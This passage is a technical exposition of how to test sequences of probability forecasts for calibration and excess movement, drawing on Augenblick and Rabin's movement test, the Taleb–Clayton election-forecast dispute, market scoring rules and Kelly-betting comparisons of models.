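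The second forecaster predicts the sum of many independent pieces of news, which arrive one at a time, but believes that each piece is typically twice as large as it really is. The central forecasts are correct at every stage, so Nordhaus's test finds nothing wrong. The distributions are too wide, so the synthetic values bunch in the middle, though they bunch less when more news is still to come. By Wilkinson and Ferro's formula, the real outcome falls in the middle half of the last forecast 82% of the time, instead of 50%. The share of synthetic values in the middle half is 61% when two pieces of news remain and 52% when ten remain. A tester who had only early forecasts would need thousands of paths to notice the error.

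The third example has three forecasts, built so that the first looks consistent with the second, and the second with the third. The synthetic values are evenly spread and independent, but comparing the first forecast with the third shows that the sequence is miscalibrated. Testers should therefore also compare forecasts that are further apart, such as Monday's with Friday's.

### What a pass or a failure can hide

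A forecaster who gives the correct base rate every day and never revises it passes all of these tests. A wrong base rate affects only the last step, when the outcome arrives. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a more extreme case, in which the tester checks forecasts against an unrelated outcome. If someone made 30 calibrated forecasts of the temperature in Paris and the tester compared them with the temperature in Tokyo, 29 of the 30 values would be unaffected, so the test would probably not reject the forecasts.

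The tests therefore mainly measure whether a forecaster is consistent, so the tester should also examine the final step separately and use a proper score. Wilkinson and Ferro suggest checking whether information the forecaster had, beyond the earlier forecasts, predicts the synthetic values. This check would catch a forecaster who ignores the news, because the news would predict how the final step turns out.

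When a pair of forecasts fails the test, only the outcomes can show which one was wrong. In the example where the range narrows from 10–30 to 15–25 every week, Monday's forecast might be too wide or Tuesday's too narrow. If a quarter of Saturdays are colder than 15 degrees and a quarter are warmer than 25, Monday's forecast was right. Similarly, a reversal from 80% to 70% might mean that the forecaster overreacted at first or gave up a good forecast too soon.

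Calibration guarantees that the revisions within one path are uncorrelated, but revisions on different questions open at the same time can still be correlated. If a ceasefire surprises everyone, the forecasts on 50 questions about that war may all move in one day. When the correlation between the revisions on any two of those questions is 0.5, the 50 questions provide about as much information about the average revision as two unrelated questions would.

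Nordhaus's 50 positive results in 51 tests are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent, since forecasts of growth, energy use and oil prices respond to many of the same shocks. Foster and Stine treat their games as independent and leave significance tests for dependent series to later work. Resampling related questions together helps only if there are many separate groups. If every question in a tournament depends on one election, there is only one group, and resampling cannot show how much of the result is due to chance.

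## Whether a forecast moves too much

A forecast can swing too widely even if no pattern links one revision to the next. A tester can detect this by comparing how much the forecast moved in total before its question resolved with how much it should have moved.

The idea comes from research on share prices. In 1981 Robert Shiller, and separately Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter, tested whether prices move more than they should. If a share's price is the best forecast of the value of its future dividends, the value investors eventually receive equals the price plus an error that nobody could foresee. Prices should therefore vary less than those values. They varied far more, and changes in dividends could not explain the difference. The test relies on a model of how investors value future dividends, so prices might fail it because the model is wrong, even if investors forecast well.

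### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Probability forecasts can be tested without such a model. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions along a path. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p), the Brier score that an honest forecaster should expect. For anyone who revises rationally, the two are equal on average, whatever the news is and whenever it arrives.

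The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the present forecast and p′ the next one. The movement in this step minus the uncertainty reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

= (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. Under the martingale property, the expected value of p′ is p, so the whole expression averages zero at every step and therefore over any stretch of a path. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement of a whole path is p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first forecast. That is 0.25 for a path that starts at 50% and 0.09 for one that starts at 10% or 90%.

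In the earlier example, where a forecast of 50% goes to 80% or 20%, Tuesday's revision is always 30 points, which adds 0.09 to movement. Wednesday's revision is 20 points with probability 0.8 and 80 points with probability 0.2, so it adds 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Expected movement is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, as it should be. Movement on any single path is either 0.13, with probability 0.8, or 0.73, with probability 0.2.

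The result depends on squaring the revisions. Suppose a calibrated forecast starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, so the forecast moves an average total of 2,500 points, while one that jumps from 50% to the outcome moves 50. The squared revisions add up to the same amount on average, because 2,500 × 0.01² and 0.5² both equal 0.25. A version of the result for the log score uses different measures of movement and uncertainty.

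The mathematicians Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir noted the equality for whole paths in a footnote in 1977, and Augenblick and Rabin later turned it into a test of forecasters. The test suits probabilities because a probability also determines the forecaster's uncertainty, which is always 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If an economist's inflation forecast jumps between 1% and 3% every month, we can't tell whether that is too much without knowing how uncertain the economist was.

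### Why moving early improves a score

Movement also explains what a time-averaged score rewards. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's path is a martingale, and the scorer fixes each day's weight in advance. On any day, the expected Brier score of the standing forecast is p(1 − p), which equals the expected movement still to come, including the last step to the outcome. Each revision therefore adds its square to the expected score of every day before it. Averaging over days of equal weight gives

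expected time-averaged score = expected value of Σ (share of the question's life before the revision) × (revision)².

In the example, half of the question's duration has passed when the forecaster revises the forecast on Tuesday, and all of it when the outcome arrives. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.205, which equals the average of the expected scores for Monday's forecast (0.25) and Tuesday's (0.16).

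Calibrated forecasters who start at 50% all have the same expected movement, so they can improve their time-averaged score only by moving earlier, which requires learning earlier. A forecaster who learns nothing until the end scores 0.25, and one who learns the outcome halfway through scores 0.125. The Australian rain forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected all began near 35%, so if they were calibrated, the summer and winter forecasts had the same expected movement of about 0.23. The summer forecasts made more of their movement early, so they should have had better time-averaged scores, although they looked less steady.

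Needless swings in a forecast can barely affect its score but still stand out clearly in a movement test. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and no news arrives for ten days, but a forecaster alternates between 60% and 40%. Each forecast is ten points off, so the expected score worsens only from 0.25 to 0.26. The nine revisions of 20 points add 0.36 to the movement, and the final step to the outcome adds 0.26 on average. The total is 0.62, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.24.

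Meteorologists have a simpler measure of unsteady forecasts, the flip-flop index. It adds up the sizes of the revisions, subtracts the gap between the highest and lowest forecast, and divides by the number of forecasts minus two. Rain forecasts of 35%, 50%, 30% and 90% have revisions of 15, 20 and 60 points and a range of 60, so the index is (95 − 60) / 2 = 17.5 points. A sequence of forecasts that only rises or only falls scores zero.

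The index is useful to people who have to rearrange their plans with each reversal. But it ignores uncertainty reduction, so it cannot show whether the reversals were justified. A forecaster who responds correctly to good news on Monday and bad news on Tuesday scores worse than one who ignores all news, who gets a perfect zero.

### Testing for excess movement

The tester subtracts the uncertainty reduction from the squared revision at each step, averages the differences and divides the average by its standard error. If the forecasts are rational and there is enough data, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are suspicious. One test can combine questions with different starting forecasts and lengths, because the expected difference for rational forecasts is zero at every step. Augenblick and Rabin also report total movement divided by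 total uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have.

The table applies this to the correct forecaster in the 50/80/20 example and to two others who react too strongly or too weakly to the same news.

| Forecaster | Tuesday's forecast | Tuesday's movement | Average movement on Wednesday | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% or 20% | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
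| Overreacts | 95% or 5% | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.385 | 1.54 |
| Underreacts | 60% or 40% | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.84 |

The errors in these forecasts appear only when the question resolves, so a test that leaves out the outcome would miss all of them. At 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so movement equals uncertainty reduction on Tuesday, however large the revision.

Excess movement can also occur without any bad revisions. If someone gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time and never changes the forecast, the last step, from forecast to outcome, has an average movement of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, compared with an uncertainty of 0.09. The ratio therefore reflects both overconfidence and needless revision. Comparing the results with and without the outcomes helps separate the two.

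A forecaster can be calibrated at each moment and still fail the test. The forecaster who forgets Tuesday's news and returns to 50% before the outcome is calibrated on each day, but the total movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43, or 1.72 times the initial uncertainty.

### How much data the test needs

A data set can contain many revisions and still be too small to test. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he makes none, a correct forecast rises slightly every day. A long campaign could produce thousands of revisions in the same direction, and a standard test would wrongly reject the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. That takes about 12 questions that start at 50%, or 33 that start at 10%.

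A single path is evidence of excess movement only if it moves a great deal. The movement of a rational forecast that starts at 50% cannot be negative and must average 0.25, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is near 1.31. Nine swings between 30% and 70% would exceed 1.31. A single path cannot be shown to move too little, because a rational forecast can climb from 50% to 100% in steps so small that its movement is almost zero.

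### Which errors the test can detect

Augenblick and Rabin relate the test to four common errors. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A forecast of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. News that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A forecaster who overreacts to the same news might move to 80%. A forecaster who neglects the base rate gives the old odds too little weight and might move to 67%. Both errors produce excess movement.

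Underreaction has the opposite effect, and so does confirmation bias, meaning giving the old forecast too much weight. Overreaction and neglect of the base rate both lead to more movement than the evidence justifies, but overreaction makes the forecaster too certain, while neglect of the base rate makes the forecaster not certain enough. Using certainty to tell them apart requires knowing what a correct forecaster would have said.

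Slight neglect can have a large effect because the forecaster forgets a little at every step. In a simulation with 20 pieces of news, raising the old odds to the power 0.95 instead of 1 increased the ratio to 1.14, and a power of 0.75 increased it to 2.44. By contrast, treating each piece of news as 15% stronger than it was gave a ratio of 1.16.

Nordhaus's regression, which predicts each revision from the one before, is less sensitive to these errors than the movement test. In simulations with 100 paths, when forecasters treated news as 20% stronger than it was, the movement test detected the error in 62% of runs and the regression in 14%. When forecasters slightly neglected the base rate, the figures were 70% and 24%. The regression should do better when a forecaster overshoots and corrects the error in the next step. Neither test is good at detecting a forecaster who starts at 60% when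 the right number is 50% and then revises correctly. A simple check for drift detected that error in 52% of runs, against 6% for the movement test.

### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

In the 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of forecasts.

| Source of the forecasts | Events | Forecasts or prices | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
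|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Algorithm of the baseball site FanGraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betting exchange Betfair, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's tournament moved their forecasts too much. The excess movement was statistically significant even after Augenblick and Rabin allowed for the news that forecasters shared and for repeated forecasts by the same person. About 64% of the 3,408 volunteers showed excess movement, and it was a lasting trait, at least among active forecasters. The correlation between a person's excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.23 for everyone and 0.71 for those who made more forecasts than average.

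This seems to conflict with Atanasov and colleagues' finding that slightly larger revisions would have improved the last forecasts of volunteers in the same project. The two samples differ, but both results could be right if people began with forecasts that were too extreme and then corrected them by too little. The ratio without the outcomes was 1.32, which supports part of this explanation because it means the volunteers' forecasts tended to move back towards 50% before the questions resolved.

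FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the past ten years. In a 2008 game, one home run raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Despite such jumps, the forecasts moved about 7% too little overall. One possible reason is that baseball had changed. If teams with a late lead win more often than they used to, an algorithm based on old games will underestimate their chances.

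The Betfair prices came from matches in progress. Augenblick and Rabin kept at most one price a minute to limit trading noise. When they also dropped very small trades, the ratio fell from 1.05 to 1.01, and by sport it ranged from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football. These prices combine the views of many bettors, so the result describes the market and not any individual.

### Weak news and strong news

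A ratio close to 1 can hide overreactions and underreactions that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had hardly studied weak evidence. In a survey of 21 papers, no experiment of the relevant kind used evidence that should move a forecast from 50% to less than 60%.

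In the new experiment, a computer chose one of two decks of cards at random, and 500 people judged which deck it was after seeing one card. For example, one deck might be 55% diamonds and 45% spades, and the other the reverse. A diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 55%. The researchers varied the mix to test 16 strengths of evidence.

People overreacted when the correct forecast was below about 64% and underreacted when it was higher. The fitted curve implies that a card that should move the forecast to 55% moves it to about 56.5%, and one that should move it to 90% moves it to only 83%. With the weakest evidence, people acted as if the cards were about twice as informative as they were. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test made both errors less.

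The researchers suggest this happens because people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely and so guess something closer to a typical strength. The errors also affected how many cards people bought. Most participants bought at least one card when the correct answer after seeing it would be only 55%, although the card was not worth its price. 81% of participants bought too few cards when the correct answer would be 73%.

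Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how strong each piece of news is. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used the time left as a substitute for the strength of the news, since a goal in the last minutes of a match usually reveals more about the winner than an early one. They divided 21,200 sporting events on Betfair into 24 time slices and compared movement with uncertainty reduction in each. They did the same with options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An option's price depends on how likely the index is to end above a given level, so a set of prices gives the probabilities that the index will fall within various ranges on a future date.

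In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game. Later, movement fell below uncertainty reduction, although in hockey movement was higher again at the very end. The options showed the same pattern over a longer period. Months before expiry, probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty barely fell. About ten trading days before expiry, uncertainty reduction overtook movement. Option prices also reflect investors' dislike of risk, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

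A regression of average movement on average uncertainty reduction across the 24 slices should have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. The slopes were between 0.81 and 0.95 for the sports and about 0.9 for the options, and all the constants were above zero. The evidence was weakest for hockey, whose slope was not significantly below 1 at the 5% level. For the sports on average, movement switched from too much to too little when a typical revision was about 12 points.

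Trading noise could account for some of the early excess movement. But independent noise can only raise movement relative to uncertainty reduction, so it cannot explain why prices moved too little near the end. That shortfall is consistent with the slow response to scores that Angelini and De Angelis measured on Kalshi. Time left is an imperfect proxy for the strength of news, because the number and mix of traders may also change during a game.

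### The dispute over election forecasts

After the 2016 US presidential election, the trader and writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that some published forecasts had changed too much to be probabilities. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) cites revisions from 48% to 15%. Taleb treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays one dollar if the candidate wins. A forecaster should be willing to buy or sell at that price.

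His main claim is that greater uncertainty about the rest of a campaign should keep forecasts closer to 50% and make them steadier. Suppose a candidate leads by two percentage points, and the change in that lead by election day follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation is four points, the candidate's chance of winning is 69%. If it is ten points, the chance is 58%, and small changes in the polls should hardly affect it.

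Most readers took the target to be the statistics site FiveThirtyEight. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, notes that the site's probability of a Hillary Clinton win ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months of the campaign. He accepts that a given lead is weaker evidence of a win when polls are volatile, but the lead also swings more widely then, and the two effects roughly cancel.

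Clayton gives the example of a race that starts level and in which the lead follows a random walk. Halfway through the campaign, the correct probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, whether the polls move a lot or very little. In one campaign out of five, it would be below 10% or above 90% at that point. Forecasts would stay near 50% only if forecasters assumed that future polls would be more volatile than past ones, and Taleb gives no reason to assume that.

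Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, reply that Taleb's paper never mentions FiveThirtyEight, although the magazine Nautilus reports that he repeatedly used the paper on Twitter against the site's founder, Nate Silver. They say they object to abrupt changes over short periods, not to a range of 55% to 85% over five months. Movement captures this difference, since a single 30-point jump adds 0.09 while thirty one-point rises add only 0.003.

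They also describe a trading strategy that exploits a forecast that moves too much. In its simplest form, the trader holds 2(p₀ − p) contracts whenever the forecast is p. This means buying when the forecast falls below its starting value and betting against the event when it rises above. If y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the profit over the whole path is

movement − (y − p₀)².

In the 50/80/20 example, a forecast of 80% makes the trader bet 0.6 contracts against the event. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If it does not, the trader gains 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These results have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average profit is zero. When the first forecasts are calibrated, the trader's average profit over many questions equals the excess movement.

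Taleb and Madeka describe the profit from a forecast that varies too much as guaranteed, but it is guaranteed only if the trader knows beforehand that the forecast will move enough to cover any possible loss. The trader in the example also profits when a rational forecast happens to swing widely. Clayton argues that a forecaster who updates consistently cannot offer anyone a sure profit, although an investor with better information can expect to make money from the forecasts.

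Both sides could be partly right. Gelman (2020), in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts*, points out that polls tend to return to earlier levels but forecasts should not, because a good forecast already allows for the return. If a candidate usually loses most of the support gained at a party convention, the probability of winning should rise little after the convention. If a model treats the whole gain as permanent, its probability will rise and then predictably fall. Gelman, a statistician who helped build *The Economist*'s 2020 election model, adds that FiveThirtyEight did not use Bayesian updating, so he would not expect its forecasts to be a martingale.

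The dispute continues in the comments on his post, where Clayton argues that nobody can tell whether FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were too volatile, and Madeka answers that the trading strategy tests exactly that. The movement test supports Madeka in principle, but one election provides very little evidence. Each full swing between 55% and 85% adds 0.09, and the last step, from about 71% to zero when Clinton lost, adds about 0.50. To pass the 1.31 mark, the forecast would have needed about nine full swings, and it had only a few. Using the forecasts for all 50 states would add little evidence, because most of them moved with the same national polls.

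### What noise does to the test

Forecasters who are unsure whether to say 62% or 66% may choose differently each day, and the resulting revisions look like responses to news. Suppose each reported forecast is the forecaster's real view plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, or five points. The difference between two reports then contains two errors, so each squared revision grows on average by

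2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

Thirty daily forecasts have 29 revisions, so the errors add 0.145 to movement. The expected movement of a whole path that starts at 50% is only 0.25. Once the small effects on the first forecast and the last step are included, the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.6, and a tester could easily mistake the noise for a strong overreaction. The errors worsen the average Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025.

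Augenblick and Rabin found a much smaller effect in their own simulation, where an error of about the same size at 50% raised the ratio only to 1.08 over 20 periods. The news in their simulation was strong, so forecasts soon came close to 0% or 100%, where errors have to be small. Errors can raise the ratio much more on a political question whose forecast stays between 30% and 70% for a month. They also estimate that noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a forecast of 50% to explain the volunteers' excess. The volunteers made only about two forecasts per question, so noise had few chances to add up.

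Noise adds more movement when forecasts are more frequent. If the tester keeps only every seventh of the 30 forecasts, four revisions remain and the errors add 0.02 instead of 0.145. The expected movement of a rational path stays at 0.25, because the equality holds for any selection of dates fixed in advance. If excess movement shrinks sharply when the tester switches from daily to weekly forecasts, that suggests noise, or overreactions that the forecaster reverses within days.

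Errors can also come from the way a survey asks for beliefs. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a US survey in which people gave probabilities for ranges of the best wage offer they might receive in the next four months. Movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this, but Brown and Chan acknowledge that wrong initial beliefs could also make the test fail. Each survey also asks about a new four-month period, so the answers concern the same quantity only if a person's prospects stay the same, and a change in those prospects would count as movement.

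A tester can measure a language model's noise directly by asking it the same question more than once. The model often gives different numbers, because it chooses its words partly at random and may find different documents if it searches. Averaging K answers a day divides the variance of the independent errors by K, and divides the movement those errors add by K as well.

| Answers averaged each day | Standard deviation of the error | Movement added over 30 days |
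|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The tester can remove the remaining bias by splitting each day's answers into two groups and averaging each group. The product of the two averages' revisions equals, on average, the true squared revision, because independent errors in the two groups cancel. The tester also needs both averages to estimate uncertainty. If a and b are the averages on a given day, a(1 − b) equals, on average, the true p(1 − p).

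Neither method removes errors that all of a day's answers share. If the model reads one misleading article on Tuesday and uses it in all ten answers, the average will be wrong too. Suppose half of the variance in the example comes from such shared errors, which differ from day to day. Averaging ten answers then reduces the added movement only from 0.145 to 0.080. The tester can measure both kinds of error by repeating the whole process, including the search, on the same day and comparing the results with those from repeating only the final answer.

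Whether to remove the noise depends on what the user sees. Augenblick and Rabin note that large random changes in someone's real beliefs are a departure from rational updating, not just a measurement problem. The test should include the noise if a service publishes one answer a day, because its users see all of it. If the service publishes the average of 20 answers, the test should use that average.

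## Letting forecasters bet against each other

The movement test can show that a path swings too much, but not which of two forecasters knew more. A time-averaged score compares two forecasters but ignores the order of their forecasts. Making forecasters bet against each other whenever they disagree addresses both problems. A forecaster makes money when others move toward their forecast, and loses money on a jump they later reverse.

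### Paying for the change in score

The economist Robin Hanson designed a simple version, the market scoring rule. All participants share one forecast, which anyone can replace at any time (Hanson, 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*). When the question resolves, each person receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. With the log score, moving the forecast from r to p earns ln(p/r) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it does not.

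| Move | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana moves 50% to 80% | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Ben moves 80% to 90% | +0.12 | −0.69 |
| Cleo repeats 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.59 | −1.61 |

In the total payout, each forecast's score is added once and subtracted once, except for the first and the last. The total is therefore the last score minus the first, however many people take part. A sponsor who starts the forecast at 50% never pays more than ln 2, or about 0.69, times the amount paid per point of score. Cleo earns nothing for copying the previous forecast, whereas under a Peer score she earns points for copying the crowd.

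The score of the replaced forecast is already fixed, so someone who moves only once does best by stating their true probability. If Ana believes 80%, she expects to gain 0.19 by moving the forecast to 80%. If she overshoots to 95%, she expects to gain only 0.05, and the next person can expect to gain 0.14 by moving it back.

Hanson showed that each move is equivalent to a trade with an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at the current forecast and changes its price after each trade. Ana's move is the same as buying 1.39 contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens, at an average price of 0.66.

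The rule has two weaknesses as a way to judge a series of revisions. When one person makes all the moves, going from 50% to 80% to 20% and back to 80% pays the same as going straight to 80%. Needless swings cost something only if a rival acts in between. People who move more than once can also gain by bluffing. Suppose the forecast is at 50% and Ana believes the right figure is 80%. She moves it to 20%, a rival takes this as bad news and moves it to 10%, and Ana then moves it to 80%. Her expected payment is 0.72, compared with 0.19 for moving straight to 80%. Hanson accepts that forecasters may be tempted to lie along the way, but points to theory in which repeated payments still lead them to agree in the end.

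### Models as bettors

Each published model produces its own sequence of forecasts. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) turns each model into a bettor and lets the bettors trade after every update. Beuoy also publishes basketball win probabilities on the site Inpredictable.

The bettors follow the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. It chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's money. At odds of o to 1, where a winning dollar earns o dollars, the fraction of the bankroll to stake is

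f = p − (1 − p)/o.

A bettor who already holds bets on the event needs a smaller stake. If b is the bettor's cash and w is the amount that the existing bets will pay if the event happens, the fraction of the cash to stake becomes

f = p − ((1 − p)/o) × (1 + w/b).

A negative f means taking the other side of the bet, and w is negative for someone who has to pay out if the event happens.

The bettors also need odds at which every stake finds a taker. If all the cash adds up to 1, the probability implied by those odds is

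m = Σ pᵢbᵢ / (1 − Σ pᵢwᵢ).

Before anyone has placed a bet, this clearing probability is the average of the forecasts, weighted by each bettor's money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock proved this in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), and Beuoy later extended the result to bettors with existing bets.

The scorer can then value each bettor's position at b + m × w before the outcome is known. Traders call this marking to market.

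### Bob and Alice

In Beuoy's example, the home team wins a basketball game. Bob and Alice each forecast its chance of winning at the start of every quarter. Bob says 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice says 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Both have an average Brier score of 0.145, because they give the same four numbers in a different order. Each starts with $50.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Clearing probability | Value of Bob's bankroll | Bob's money if the home team wins | Bob's money if it loses |
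|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $61.54 | $28.57 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $45.05 | $45.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66.5% | $45.05 | $33.88 | $67.21 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $40.55 | $40.55 |

In the first quarter, Bob stakes $21.43 on the home team at 65%. When he lowers his forecast to Alice's 50%, the bet is worth less than he paid for it, and they cancel it at the new price. In the third quarter, Alice backs the home team and Bob takes the other side. He loses again when he raises his forecast to her 80%.

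By the fourth quarter they agree, so neither has a bet left and the result of the game no longer affects them. Bob has lost $9.45, which is 9% of their combined $100 and 19% of his own money.

Beuoy's formulas reduce to a simple rule for each step. If m is the clearing probability now and m′ is the next one, a bettor with forecast p has their bankroll multiplied by

1 + (p − m)(m′ − m) / (m(1 − m)).

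A bettor's bankroll grows when the clearing probability next moves towards their side, and shrinks when it moves away. Bob's first step multiplies his bankroll by 1 + 0.15 × (−0.15) / 0.2275, or about 0.90, which reduces it from $50 to $45.05. At the last step, m′ is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster therefore profits if their disagreement with the others predicts the next revision. A regression on past revisions tests for the same kind of predictability in a single path.

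One game is little evidence that Alice is the better forecaster. Bob may have been right to say 80% before a poor first quarter and to drop to 50% after it.

### The bankroll as a Bayesian weight

Suppose that one of the two models is correct, and that a scorer initially gives each an even chance of being the one. If the home team wins, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on Bob's model by the probability he gave to a win and divides by the overall probability of a win. Using the forecasts from the first quarter, this is

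0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65 = 61.5%.

If the home team loses, the weight is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.35, or 28.6%. The weights for a win and a loss are Bob's $61.54 and $28.57 as shares of the $100. Kelly betting divides the money among bettors as Bayes' rule would divide belief among their models, so Beuoy calls a model's share of the money its credibility. Each model's bankroll at the end of one game is its starting weight for the next.

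When each forecaster makes only one forecast per question, betting adds nothing to the log score. Beygelzimer and colleagues' formulas imply that the logarithm of the ratio between two bankrolls changes by exactly the difference in the bettors' total log scores. When forecasts are revised, betting can give different results from averaging the log score over plays. If nobody's forecast changes for 100 plays, the bankrolls do not change either, but the average counts the same disagreement 100 times.

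The Bayesian reading is less exact before a question resolves. A full Bayesian update would use the probability each model gave to the news itself, such as a 12–0 scoring run. A probability path does not include this, so the method uses the next clearing probability as a stand-in for the outcome. The Bayesian reading also assumes that one of the models is correct, which is seldom true.

### Simulations with a known answer

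Beuoy tested the method on an invented game like volleyball, in which the first team to 100 points wins but must lead by two. In each case he simulated 10,000 games and counted how often the correct model scored better than an incorrect one.

| Correct model's chance of winning a point | Incorrect model | Bankroll | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Says 53% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
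| 53% | Says 50% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% | Gives 10% weight to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 50% | Drifts at random between 40% and 60% | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The bankroll does best against the two models whose forecasts move without reason. The model with false recency bias raises its estimate of a team's chances after a good run, then loses money each time the run ends and the estimate falls back.

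The averages pick the right model more often in the second row, but only because they nearly always favour the model that rated the eventual winner higher, and a team with a 53% chance on each point wins about 80% of games. This doesn't help in the first row, where each team wins half the time and the averages pick the right model only 49.9% of the time. A scorer who does not know which of the two models is correct should average the two rows, which gives 65.7% for the bankroll and 65.2% for the averages. Neither method could do much better, because even a direct comparison of the points won would pick the right model only about 66% of the time.

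The gap appears over several games. Beuoy paired 11 point probabilities from 45% to 55%, which gives 110 combinations of a correct and an incorrect model, and played each series 1,000 times. The bankroll carried over from game to game, and the other two scores were averages over every point played so far.

| Games played | Bankroll more accurate | Averages more accurate | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 46 | 14 |
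| 5 | 98 | 11 | 1 |
| 25 | 76 | 3 | 31 |
| 50 | 61 | 2 | 47 |

These counts do not show how large the advantage was in each combination. The methods tie after 50 games because by then they all find the right model almost every time. Beuoy compared the bankroll only with plain averages over every point, not with a movement test.

Evidence builds slowly during a game. After 100 points, the correct model held an average of 58.2% of the money against the model with recency bias, and 52.1% against the model that forecast 53%.

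### One play can decide the contest

In real games nobody knows which model is correct, and small differences can have a large effect on the bankroll. Beuoy compared ESPN's model with one from the Open Source Football project in four NFL games. ESPN had the better average Brier score, 0.251 against 0.282, but the open-source model ended with 54.3% of the money on average.

The two measures differed most clearly on Seattle's win over Philadelphia in December 2023. ESPN had rated Seattle higher for most of the game, which helped ESPN's average. With 33 seconds left and Seattle four points behind, the open-source model gave Seattle a 29.4% chance of winning and ESPN gave it 18.8%. Seattle then scored a touchdown, and the open-source model's share of the money jumped from 54% to 63%.

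Beuoy also set his own basketball model against FiveThirtyEight's over the 2023 NBA playoffs, carrying the bankrolls through 84 games and more than 31,000 plays. FiveThirtyEight finished with 63.8% of the combined bankroll. In one game, Boston was a point behind when Derrick White caught a rebound and scored at the buzzer. Between the rebound and the shot, FiveThirtyEight gave Boston a 19% chance of winning and Beuoy's model gave it 5%. That play raised FiveThirtyEight's share from 47% to 69%. Without it, FiveThirtyEight would have finished with roughly 41%, and Beuoy's model would have won.

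Beuoy defends the jump as correct Bayesian reasoning, since an event is strong evidence when one model considers it nearly four times as likely as the other does. But the play-by-play record happens to list the rebound and the shot separately, and merging them would have removed the forecasts that decided the contest. FiveThirtyEight's final advantage of 1.8 to 1 is also weak by the standard of sequential tests, which require a gambler to multiply the starting money by 20.

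### Results depend on the rivals

A forecaster's share of the money shows only how well it did relative to the others in the betting. Suppose a series of events each have a 50% chance, and one forecaster always gives 80% while its only rival always gives 90%. After 20 events, the first will typically hold more than 99% of the money, though a third forecaster that always gave 50% would typically have won nearly all of it from both.

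The choice of rivals can even reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a third bettor joins Bob and Alice, with so much money that her forecasts set the price, and she says 50%, 60%, 80% and 80%. Bob's early 80% now makes him money, because the price rises from 50% to 60% while he holds his bet. In the second quarter he and Alice make the same forecast, and after the third the price doesn't move, so nothing else separates them. Bob finishes with 12% more money than Alice, although each made the same forecasts as before the third bettor joined.

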